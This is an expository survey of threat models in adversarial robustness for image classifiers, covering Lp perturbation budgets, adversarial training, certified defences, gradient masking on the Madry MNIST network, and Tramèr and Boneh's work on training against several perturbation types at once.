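# Threat-model scope in adversarial robustness and what narrow assumptions cost

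## What a threat model assumes

Adversarial robustness is the study of how machine-learning models behave when someone tries to make them fail. Most of the work concerns adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered so that a trained model gets them wrong. In the textbook case, the attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph, a person sees no difference, and an image classifier assigns the photograph to the wrong class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of these inputs to Biggio and colleagues, who showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks at test time, and to Szegedy and colleagues, who independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers.

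Researchers have since proposed many defences, but none can stop every possible alteration. An attacker without limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. A defence therefore needs a threat model, which is a description of the attacker it should stop, covering what that attacker wants, knows and can change. A defence can do everything its designers claimed and still fail in use because the real attacker differs from the one they described.

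### Goal, knowledge and permitted changes

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that without one, the claim that a model is robust is either untestable or trivial to refute. They divide the threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks in nearly the same way in its taxonomy of the field.

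The attacker's goal may be to cause any error or one particular wrong answer. Sometimes only one direction of error is useful. A malware author, for example, wants a detector to pass a malicious file as harmless and has no use for a harmless file being flagged as malicious.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from full access to the model and its defences ("white-box") to none, with partial ("black-box") access in between, such as a limited number of queries to the model. White-box evaluation is the most common choice because it allows the strongest attacks, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). Carlini and colleagues also give a reason from cryptography: a defender should assume that the method will leak, and should keep secret only something easy to replace, like a key.

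The permitted changes are the hardest part of a threat model to specify. For images, researchers usually allow any change that is small under some measure of distance, assuming that a small change doesn't alter the true class. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters, since the attacker may rewrite as much of the file as he likes provided it still does its damage. The timing of the change matters too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives separate threat models for attackers who alter an input to a finished model and attackers who corrupt the training data.

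Because so much depends on these choices, an attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's intended result) means little on its own. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing such rates across threat models.

### The single-attack game

The permitted changes can be written as a set. For an input $x$, the attack space $T(x)$ contains every altered input that the threat model allows. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, use it to describe most existing research as a game between a defender and an attacker:

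1. The defender, who knows $T$, chooses a defence algorithm, meaning a procedure that turns training data into a model.
2. The attacker chooses an attack procedure that returns, for each input $x$, some altered input inside $T(x)$. He may study the defence algorithm first.
3. The defender runs the algorithm and deploys the resulting model.
4. The attacker alters the test inputs, and the defender measures the model's error on them.
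5. The defender wins if this error stays below one threshold and the error on unaltered inputs stays below another.

The second threshold in step 5 matters because training a model to withstand attacks often lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs. It matters more that $T$ binds both players. The attacker can search $T(x)$ in any way but cannot leave it, so a win for the defender applies only to $T$. The game also has no step for what happens when somebody later discovers a damaging change that $T$ omitted. Dai and colleagues observe that a defender who loses can only start again with another algorithm.

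### Measuring the size of a change

In image research $T(x)$ is nearly always a ball around $x$: all inputs within some distance $\varepsilon$, the attacker's budget. The distance comes from a family of measures known as Lp norms. Let $\delta$ be the change, with one number $\delta_i$ for each pixel. The three norms that matter most here are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

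L∞ is the largest single change, L2 the ordinary Euclidean length, and L1 the total of the absolute changes.

A 28-by-28 greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One attacker shifts every pixel by 0.3, which makes the whole image greyer. Another turns four black pixels white and leaves the other 780 unchanged.

| Change | L∞ size | L2 size | L1 size |
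|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 235.2 |
| Four pixels from 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Under an L∞ budget of 0.3, the grey wash just fits, while the four white dots exceed the budget more than threefold. Under an L2 budget of 2, the dots just fit, while the wash is more than four times too large. An attacker who spread that L2 budget evenly could change each pixel by only about 0.07. Each budget allows a change that the other excludes, so neither is the stricter test.

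Some changes that a person would call trivial are large in all three norms. Moving the digit two pixels sideways doesn't change how a person reads it, but it flips pixels along the edge of each stroke between black and white. Carlini and colleagues concede that Lp budgets are "highly limited" as a description of real threats, but defend them as a useful exercise because a model that fails against small Lp changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers.

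### Training and proving inside the attack space

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, the objective is

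$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{x' \in T(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right].$$

For each training input $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker finds the permitted alteration that increases the model's loss the most (the inner maximisation). The defender chooses the parameters that minimise the average of these worst losses (the outer minimisation).

In practice, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the image back into $T(x)$ if the step has left it, and repeats. The model then trains on the resulting image. If PGD misses the worst alteration, training minimises something lower than the true worst-case loss, which is why Brau and colleagues class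 adversarial training as a defence without guarantees. The objective also doesn't reward the model for withstanding changes that $T$ leaves out. Mądry and colleagues worked with L∞ balls and left richer notions of similarity to future research.

A certified defence replaces the search for attacks with a proof. As Zhao explains, a failed attack may mean that the model is robust or only that the search missed something, whereas a certificate proves that no change in the stated set can alter the answer. One method caps the network's Lipschitz constant $K$, the most its vector of class scores can move per unit of change in the input, with both distances measured in L2. If the top class leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, then no change smaller than $m/(\sqrt{2}K)$ can alter the answer. For $m = 1$ and $K = 1$, this bound is about 0.71.

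The proof covers less than people may assume. On the digit image, an L2 radius of 0.71, spread evenly, is about 0.025 per pixel, a twelfth of the grey wash above. Larger radii are hard to get. For randomised smoothing, a certified method that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the certified radii as typically smaller than changes people cannot see. As Brau and colleagues stress, the certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a confidently wrong prediction may also be certified. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly both with and without an attack. The word "certified" can also make people forget that the proof covers only a specified set of changes. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply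 Model Security* (2025) gives rotations and translations as changes that an Lp certificate is unlikely to cover.

### Scoring a model against several attack types

A defender who worries about more than one kind of change can list several attack spaces $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and measure the error in each. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define two ways of combining the results. Let $\ell(x')$ be 1 if the model errs on $x'$ and 0 otherwise. Then

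$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in T_i(x)} \ell(x')\right], \qquad R_{\text{max}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in T_1(x)\, \cup \cdots \cup\, T_n(x)} \ell(x')\right].$$

The average error $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the mean of the error rates measured separately under each attack type. The worst-type error $R_{\text{max}}$ is the error rate when the attacker can choose the most effective attack type for each input. Union accuracy is $1 - R_{\text{max}}$.

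Average error and worst-type error can differ widely. If a classifier errs on 30 of 100 images under L∞ attack and on 30 under L1 attack, its average error is 30%. Its worst-type error is also 30% if the same images fail both times, but 60% if the two groups have no image in common. Tramèr and Boneh consider the worst-type figure more natural for security, and an attacker seems to have little reason to use each method equally often. Even the worst-type figure covers only the perturbation sets the defender has listed, and an attacker who applies two kinds of change to the same image may produce an input outside all of them.

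### Weak tests and out-of-scope attackers

A defence that looked strong on publication can later fail for either of two reasons, which people often confuse. The original test may have been too weak to find adversarial examples in the stated attack space, or the claim may have been sound but the attacker went outside that space. Better testing exposes the first problem but doesn't address the second, because the designers never claimed to cover what the attacker did.

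Weak tests are the better documented of the two. The remedy is the adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on making the model's gradients useless to an attacker. Some, for example, passed the image through a clean-up step that has no usable gradient, which PGD needs. Athalye and colleagues ran the clean-up step as normal to compute the model's answer, but computed the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. This approximation was good enough because such a step is built to change the image very little. With this and related techniques they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Four of the seven, tested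 without any added adversarial training, fell to 0% accuracy. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, in line with the 46% its designers had reported.

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with some form of adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen such defences they examined. One defence kept only the largest activations in each layer, which made the model's output change abruptly and its gradients unreliable. The attackers averaged over 20,000 small random changes to the input to estimate a usable gradient, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

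Tramèr and colleagues tested each defence under the threat model for which its designers had claimed robustness, which was an Lp budget in every case, and Athalye and colleagues had followed the same rule. They reasoned that adversarial examples are often easy to find outside the threat model, but finding them inside it proves the original claim false. Carlini and colleagues make this a norm for the field. If a defence claims robustness to L2 changes up to 1.5, then an L∞ attack on it may be important research, but it "is not a break of the defense".

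The rule is a fair way to compare researchers' results. But it also means that these famous collapses showed only that the defences had been poorly tested, and provide no evidence about how they would fare against an attacker outside the budget. The usual tools have the same limit. AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks that *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a popular benchmark, searches only within the norm and budget the tester sets. Weak tests also persist. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that researchers had kept using fixed attacks to evaluate new defences against the reconstruction of a model's training data.

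Evidence about attackers outside a threat model has to come from experiments that deliberately include them. Changing only the attack budget can be enough to affect robustness. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) tested models trained at one budget against attacks at others, and at nearly every test budget the best model was the one trained for it. Changing the kind of attack can have a larger effect. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that training a detector on realistic edits to program files gave it no protection against PGD, and that training on PGD did not reliably help against the edits. The paper describes robustness as a property of "the model-threat pairing".

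The two problems can also occur together. A model trained against attacks in one norm may give misleading gradients to attacks in another (gradient masking), so a weak test can miss a weakness outside the threat model. Researchers disagree about how far a defender should widen the threat model in response, because a broader one also has drawbacks.

Narrow assumptions tend to take one of three forms. The defender may measure every change in one norm, as when the designer of a digit classifier prepares for a grey tint over the whole image but the attacker adds four white dots. The defender may expect inputs to change in only one way, as when a malware detector is designed for attackers who add content to a file but not for those who remove it. Or the defender may protect only one route into the model, as when the developer of a language model with published parameters makes it hard to retrain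 for misuse but overlooks that anyone can edit its internal activations directly.

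## A digit classifier hardened against small changes to every pixel

One of the first models to hold up under strong white-box attack was a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a public collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images in greyscale. Mądry and colleagues built it to withstand an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.3, who can change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This budget is large because, as they point out, an attacker who could change each pixel by more than 0.5 could turn any image a uniform grey, making it impossible to classify.

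The network has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and one large layer that combines their outputs. After ordinary training, it correctly classified 99.2% of unaltered test images but 6.4% of images altered by an attack that takes a single full-sized gradient step. Mądry and colleagues used PGD with 40 steps of 0.01 for adversarial training, starting each attack from a random point inside the budget.

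The hardened network scored 98.8% on unaltered images and 93.2% against the attack used in training. Accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest attack the researchers tried, which ran PGD for 100 steps from 20 starting points. The researchers then published the network and invited others to break it within the same limit on pixel changes.

Their formal goal covered only L∞ changes, but in one test they also attacked the network with PGD under L2 budgets. They reported "significant resistance" even at an L2 size of 4.5, where the changes were large enough to confuse a person. The L∞ result has held up well, but the L2 result was badly wrong, and it took two years for anyone to explain why.

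### Warnings in the first year

The first objection was to the limit of 0.3 per pixel. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit and used an attack that keeps a mixture of the L1 and L2 sizes of the change small. They prepared their images on three undefended networks of the same design and ran them through the hardened one. In one setting, 39.9% of the images fooled it, with an average L1 change of 19. In a stronger setting, 94.5% did, with an average of 34. A PGD attack reached 99.9%, but with an average L1 change of 270.

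Sharma and Chen argued that L∞ was a poor measure of what people notice, because their images looked far less distorted than PGD images with a similar L∞ size. The comparison supports that claim, but it is weaker evidence that the network was fragile. An L1 change of 34 is equivalent to turning 34 black pixels white, and the L2 size of the changes averaged 4.2, close to the level that Mądry and colleagues thought might confuse people. But Sharma and Chen never used the hardened network to design their images, and a direct attack might have needed much smaller changes.

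They also tried the obvious fix of training with a larger perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.3, their retrained network scored 91% under attack. At 0.4 and above, it scored about 11% even on unaltered images, roughly the accuracy of predicting the same digit every time.

Another warning came from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), which Mądry, one of the defenders, wrote with Engstrom, Tran and colleagues. They attacked classifiers by rotating images up to 30 degrees and shifting them up to 3 pixels in each direction. They tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 in all, and counted an image as misclassified if any combination caused an error. The attack cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99% to 26%. They concluded that robustness to pixel changes doesn't imply robustness to rotations and shifts.

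The attacker in these experiments needs only the model's answers, not its gradients. Gradient methods did worse than the exhaustive search because the loss rises and falls many times as the image turns. On MNIST, adding randomly turned and shifted images to the training data largely solved the problem. The weakness to shifts also appears in models that classify photographs. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed state-of-the-art models' internal representations of about 40% of test images.

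### Four pixels

Schott, Rauber and colleagues ran a much broader set of attacks on the network that Mądry's group had released, in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). For each image, they recorded the smallest change with which any attack caused an error. They confirmed the original claim within the L∞ budget, where the network was 88% accurate. Measured in L2 distance, the median change was 1.4 for this network and 1.1 for an undefended one. In Mądry and colleagues' own plot, the median for their network was above 5.

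Adversarial training made the network worse against an attacker who changes a few pixels completely. The attacker had to alter a median of 4 pixels (a measure known as L0) to fool the hardened network, compared with 9 for the undefended one. When the attacker could alter 12 pixels, the hardened network got 0% of the images right and the undefended network 19%.

In 2019 Tramèr and Boneh repeated the comparison with networks they trained themselves, using the same architecture and 1,000 test images. They trained each network against one kind of attack or none. The L1 budget of 10 is enough to change ten pixels from black to white.

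| Trained against | Unaltered images | L∞ (0.3) | L1 (10) | L2 (2) | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |

With 1,000 images, each of the low scores has a sampling error of about one percentage point. L∞ training therefore added nothing measurable against L1 attacks and at most a little against L2 attacks. The networks trained against L1 attacks resisted L2 attacks fairly well, and vice versa, but they had almost no resistance to L∞ attacks.

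Rotations and shifts separated the defenses even more clearly. In a separate comparison, an L∞-trained network scored 91.4% under L∞ attack and 0.2% when the attacker could choose the worst rotation and shift from Engstrom and colleagues' range. A network trained on rotations and shifts scored 94.6% against them and 0.0% under L∞ attack. The undefended network in this comparison scored 0.0% on rotations and shifts, far below the 26% that Engstrom and colleagues reported. Architecture may explain the gap, since their MNIST network averaged its features over the whole image before classifying it, which should make the position of a stroke matter less.

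### What the network had learned

The hardened network is small enough for a person to inspect. Mądry and colleagues looked at its first layer and found that only 3 of the 32 filters were in use, each with a single non-zero weight. A filter with one weight doesn't detect edges or curves. It copies the image, multiplies it by a constant and passes the result through the network's usual activation function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a pixel of brightness $x$ the output is

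$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha(x - \varepsilon)) = \max(0,\ \alpha(x - \varepsilon)).$$

This is a threshold filter. It gives zero for every pixel darker than $\varepsilon$, and above that point its output grows in proportion to the brightness. Tramèr and Boneh found thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7 in these networks. In one of Mądry's, the multipliers $\alpha$ were between 0.6 and 1.34, but a rounder number makes the arithmetic easier to follow. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$:

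| Pixel | Brightness | Filter output |
|---|---|---|
| Black, unaltered | 0 | 0 |
| Black, raised by the full L∞ budget | 0.3 | 0 |
| Black, raised much further | 0.8 | 5 |
| White, lowered by the full L∞ budget | 0.7 | 4 |
| White, unaltered | 1 | 7 |

Most of an MNIST image is black background. An L∞ attacker can raise all of those pixels to 0.3, and the filter's output will still be zero. The attacker can also dim the white strokes to 0.7, but they still give an output of 4, well above the background. Little of a faint pattern spread over the whole image therefore gets through the first layer, even though that attack seems the most threatening.

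An attacker limited by L1 or L2 can put the whole budget into a few pixels. An L2 budget of 2 spread evenly over the image leaves every background pixel far below the threshold. If the same budget goes into six background pixels, it raises each to about 0.8, and the filter outputs about 5 at each, so they look much like parts of a stroke.

Thresholds are also easy to build by hand, which raises doubts about how much of the L∞ result came from adversarial training. Schott and colleagues took an ordinary network, rounded every pixel to black or white before classification, and got 64% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3. They concluded that the hardened network did not do much better than rounding. The two networks had the same median L∞ distance, 0.34, but the hardened one was 24 percentage points more accurate at 0.3, the budget it was trained for. Mądry and colleagues had tried building the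 learned tricks into a network without adversarial training, and PGD fooled it on every test image. One likely reason is that rounding erases small changes to both black and white pixels, whereas a threshold filter lets changes to white pixels through.

### How the thresholds hid the weakness

The same filters explain why the L2 test in the original paper went wrong. PGD relies on the gradient of the loss, which is zero for a black pixel under a threshold filter because the filter's output stays at zero until the pixel's brightness passes 0.3. Through these filters, the gradient is therefore the same for a pixel that would ruin the classification at 0.8 and one that would have no effect at any brightness. The other 29 filters still let a weak signal through, but it carries little information about what happens beyond the threshold.

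This is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. To expose it, Tramèr and Boneh compared gradient-based attacks with attacks that use only the model's predicted label. The Boundary Attack, for L2, starts from an image the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The Pointwise Attack, which Schott and colleagues introduced and Tramèr and Boneh used for L1, adds black and white specks until the model misclassifies the image, then restores pixels one at a time wherever the image stays misclassified. The table gives the model's accuracy under each attack.

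| Network | L2, by gradient (PGD) | L2, answers only | L1, by gradient | L1, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 11.0% | 31.0% | 13.0% | 72.1% |
| L∞-trained | 78.1% | 14.0% | 66.9% | 15.0% |

The gradient attacks are stronger on the undefended network, but on the L∞-trained network they are weaker by more than 50 points in both norms. They have more information than the other attacks and should not do worse, so this reversal is good evidence that the L∞-trained network's gradients are misleading.

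A defender who relied on PGD alone would even have picked the model less robust to L2 attacks. Under L2 PGD, the L∞-trained network scored 78.1% and the network trained against L2 attacks scored 74.7%, but under all the L2 attacks together they scored 11.3% and 71.8%. L2 PGD also overstated the robustness of the network Mądry's group had trained. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) reports that L2 PGD broke that network only at perturbation sizes above 6, more than four times the median of 1.4 that Schott and colleagues found with the Boundary Attack.

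The L∞ score doesn't have the same problem. If no pixel moves by more than 0.3, nearly all pixels stay on the same side of the thresholds. The loss is flat there but has no sudden steps, so PGD can increase it. This is consistent with the measurements under L∞, where PGD reduced accuracy to 91.1%, while an attack that used only the model's predictions left it at 98.5%.

Researchers have disagreed about how much to blame the defenders. Schott and colleagues said the defence "overfits" the L∞ norm. Tramèr and Boneh called that word somewhat unfair, since the model did what it was trained to do. Their objection is fair for the L∞ claim, which was explicit and has held. The remark about L2 resistance is harder to excuse, though Mądry and colleagues had no obvious reason in 2017 to distrust an attack that worked so well in L∞, the norm they had trained for.

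### An attempt at one robust model

Schott and colleagues also tried to build a better classifier. They reasoned that an ordinary network only learns what separates the digits from one another, so it can give a confident answer for an image that looks like no digit. Their model, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), learns what each digit looks like, using ten generative models, one per digit. Each can generate many versions of its digit by varying a short list of numbers $z$.

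To classify an image $x$, ABS searches for the best drawing of a 0, the best drawing of a 1, and so on, and picks the digit with the best score. Leaving out constants, the score for digit $c$ is

$$\ell_c(x) = \max_{z}\left[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|G_c(z) - x\|_2^2 \;-\; P(z)\right],$$

where $G_c(z)$ is the drawing, $\sigma$ sets how heavily a mismatch counts, and $P(z)$ is a penalty for unusual values of $z$. The first term is the squared L2 distance between the drawing and the image. A small L2 change to the image can therefore shift the score only gradually, and Schott and colleagues used this to derive a lower bound on the change needed to alter the answer. The bound averaged 0.69 over the test set, assuming that the search finds the best drawing each time.

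A second version, Binary ABS, first rounds each pixel to black or white. The table gives accuracy under the strongest combination of attacks in each norm. The L2 budget here was 1.5, smaller than Tramèr and Boneh's, so the L2 columns of the two studies are not comparable.

| Model | Unaltered images | L∞ (0.3) | L2 (1.5) | L0 (12 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
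| Undefended network with rounding | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

ABS did very well in L2 and L0 but failed in L∞. The formula suggests this is because a change of 0.3 to every pixel is very large in L2, so it can easily outweigh the difference between two drawings. Rounding removed most of the L∞ weakness but halved the L2 score, probably because a greyish pixel near 0.5 now needs only a tiny change to switch from black to white. Binary ABS had the most even results of the five, but neither version was strong in all three norms.

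The ranking also depends on the budget. Schott and colleagues note that Mądry's network leads at an L∞ budget of 0.3, the value its designers trained it for, but that Binary ABS would be far ahead at 0.35. They therefore preferred median distances, which don't depend on a cut-off.

They acknowledged the limits of their evidence. ABS runs a search each time it classifies an image, which makes its gradients hard to compute and may have protected it from attacks much as thresholds protected Mądry's network. They designed one attack specifically for ABS and released the model for others to test. The method also needed a lot of computation, because it tried 8,000 random starting points per digit for every image, and in a preliminary trial on CIFAR-10 it reached only 54% accuracy without any attack.

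### MNIST as a test since then

These results damaged MNIST's reputation as a test of robustness, because its nearly black-and-white pixels make L∞ defence unusually easy. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) gives another reason to distrust high MNIST scores. It reports that attacks are harder to optimise on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, probably because MNIST images lie so close to the limits of the allowed pixel range. A search for independent directions in which a small change causes an error found fewer than 30 for over 95% of MNIST images, and more than 50 for every CIFAR-10 image.

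Researchers still use the dataset, mostly for demonstrations and checking new theory. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) uses it to illustrate basic attacks and presents its own simple defence as a baseline rather than strong protection. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) adopts the old budget of 0.3 because earlier work had used it. Much of the field has moved on to language models, although *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that progress was slow even on "toy" problems such as small perturbations.

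In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh argued for continuing to use MNIST a while longer. Thresholds made it easy to defend against L∞ attacks alone, but became an obstacle when they trained one network against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together. They could not get that network's union accuracy much above 50%. They saw little reason to expect current methods to succeed on harder images if they failed on ones this simple.

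## Training against several kinds of change at once

The obvious way to fix a classifier that fails against attacks missing from its training is to train it on those attacks too. Keeping a separate network for each attack doesn't solve the problem, because when an L∞-trained network and an L1-trained network disagree about an image, the defender doesn't know which attack he is facing and can't tell which answer to trust. Tramèr and Boneh warn that a combination of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of change, may be robust to neither. They instead trained single networks against several attack types, using two strategies.

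Both strategies run every attack on each training image. Under the "max" strategy, the network then trains only on the altered image with the highest loss. Under the "avg" strategy, it trains on all of them. For attack spaces $T_1, \dots, T_n$, the objectives are

$$\text{max:}\;\; \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i}\,\max_{x' \in T_i(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right], \qquad \text{avg:}\;\; \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{x' \in T_i(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right].$$

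The max strategy is meant to lower the error on the worst attack type, and the avg strategy is meant to lower the average error across types. The computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of attack types, because each type requires its own search on every image.

Tramèr and Boneh also had to build a faster L1 attack. The standard L1 version of PGD changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient at each step, which is too slow for training. Their version changes many high-gradient values at once. When they kept that number fixed during training, the network learned to withstand that attack but not L1 changes in general, so they chose the number at random each time.

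### Why one classifier may not be enough

If joint training falls short, either the training method is poor or no classifier could do better. Tramèr and Boneh found a simple two-class task where no classifier could do better. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature equals $y$ most of the time, say 95%, and $-y$ otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, so on its own it carries very little information about $y$, but together the weak features are informative.

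When $d = 100$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the weak features for class +1 add up to 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so the sign of their sum gives the right label 97.7% of the time. A defender can therefore choose between two good classifiers, one using the strong feature and one using the sum.

Suppose an L∞ attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.4$. He can't flip the strong feature, which would take a change of 2, but he can move every weak feature's mean from 0.2 to −0.2. An L1 attacker whose changes can total at most 2 can flip the strong feature, but then he can't change the weak ones at all. If he changes only the weak features instead, he moves their sum by at most 2, and the sum still gives the right label 96.4% of the time. A defender who faces only one of these attacks can easily withstand it by relying on the features that attack affects little.

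Against both attacks he has no such choice:

| True class | Attack | Strong feature, most of the time | Mean of each weak feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | L1 flips the strong feature | −1 | +0.2 |
| −1 | L∞ shifts the weak features | −1 | +0.2 |
| +1 | L∞ shifts the weak features | +1 | −0.2 |
| −1 | L1 flips the strong feature | +1 | −0.2 |

The inputs in the top two rows have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels. The same is true of the bottom two. Let $p$ be the share of inputs in the top pair that a classifier labels +1, and $q$ the share in the bottom pair. Its accuracy under each attack is then

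$$A_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p + 1 - q\right), \qquad A_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - p + q\right).$$

Any classifier's error rates under the two attacks add up to 1, so its average error and its error under the worse attack are both at least one half. A classifier that always answers +1 does just as well. Tramèr and Boneh call such attacks mutually exclusive perturbations.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for L∞ changes and image rotations. In their model, the features sit on a grid, and a small rotation or shift can move the strong feature to any of a fixed number of positions, hiding it among the weak ones. A classifier can ignore all those positions, but it then depends on weak features that an L∞ attacker can reverse. Shifts of up to three pixels allow 49 positions. With that many positions and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has an error rate under 10% against L∞ changes,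 and another has an error rate under 10% against rotations. They estimated that any single classifier would have an average error rate of at least about 42.5% across the two kinds of change.

The toy task doesn't prove that the same trade-off exists for photographs. Each of its attacks is just large enough to reverse all the evidence from one kind of feature, and the task contains no third kind. A person can usually still recognise a digit or an animal after either attack, which suggests that real images contain information that survives both. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler than real data. They hypothesise that current networks rely on superficial statistics that behave somewhat like the weak features. If so, the trade-off would come from the networks rather than the images.

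### What joint training achieved

On MNIST, the max strategy gave a union accuracy of 52.4% against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks, and the avg strategy gave 49.9%. The three networks trained against a single norm each scored at least 71.8% against their own attacks. If the same images were hard for all three, a single network with no trade-off could reach a union accuracy of 71.8%. Gradient masking explains part of the gap. Accuracy on unaltered images was 97.2% for max and 97.3% for avg, one to two points below the single-norm networks.

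CIFAR-10 is a better test because it has no easy brightness threshold. Tramèr and Boneh allowed L∞ changes of up to 4/255, or four of the 255 brightness steps, and L1 changes of up to 2000/255, about 7.8. In a separate comparison, they replaced the L1 attack with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels.

| Trained against | Unaltered images | L∞ | Other attack | Union accuracy |
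|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (tested with L1) | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| L∞ and L1, avg | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| L∞ and L1, max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |
| L∞ (tested with rotations) | 92.0% | 71.0% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Rotations | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| L∞ and rotations, avg | 93.6% | 67.8% | 78.2% | 65.2% |
| L∞ and rotations, max | 93.1% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 65.7% |

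The L∞-trained network lost most of its robustness when the attacker switched to L1. Joint training recovered most of it, reaching 61.1% compared with an ideal of 66.2%, but lowered L∞ accuracy by about five points. It barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The L1-trained network reached 53.1% without training on L∞ attacks, so the choice of a single norm made a larger difference than going from one norm to two.

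For most images, the jointly trained networks withstood either every attack type or none. They also fitted the training images perfectly, so the remaining errors came from a failure to generalise. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they couldn't learn features that survived both attacks.

The rotation experiment suggests that the training method is partly responsible for the jointly trained network's lower score. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at the edges, so a simple rule could send images with such pixels to the rotation-trained network and all others to the L∞-trained one. This combination would match the two specialists' average score of about 76.8%, while the network trained with the avg strategy scored 73.0%. A better classifier for the average measure therefore existed, but adversarial training didn't find it. This is weaker evidence about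 the worst-type measure, because an attacker who knew the rule might be able to trick it.

### Attackers who mix two kinds of change

Union accuracy doesn't measure robustness to an attacker who combines two kinds of change in one image. Tramèr and Boneh tested such combinations with "affine" attacks, in which the attacker uses a fraction $\beta$ of one budget and the remaining $1 - \beta$ of the other. With $\beta = 0.5$ on MNIST, for example, the attacker may rotate the digit by up to 15 degrees, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels and then change every pixel by up to 0.15.

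| Dataset and attacks | One kind per image | Mixtures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ and rotations | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotations | 65.7% | 56.0% |
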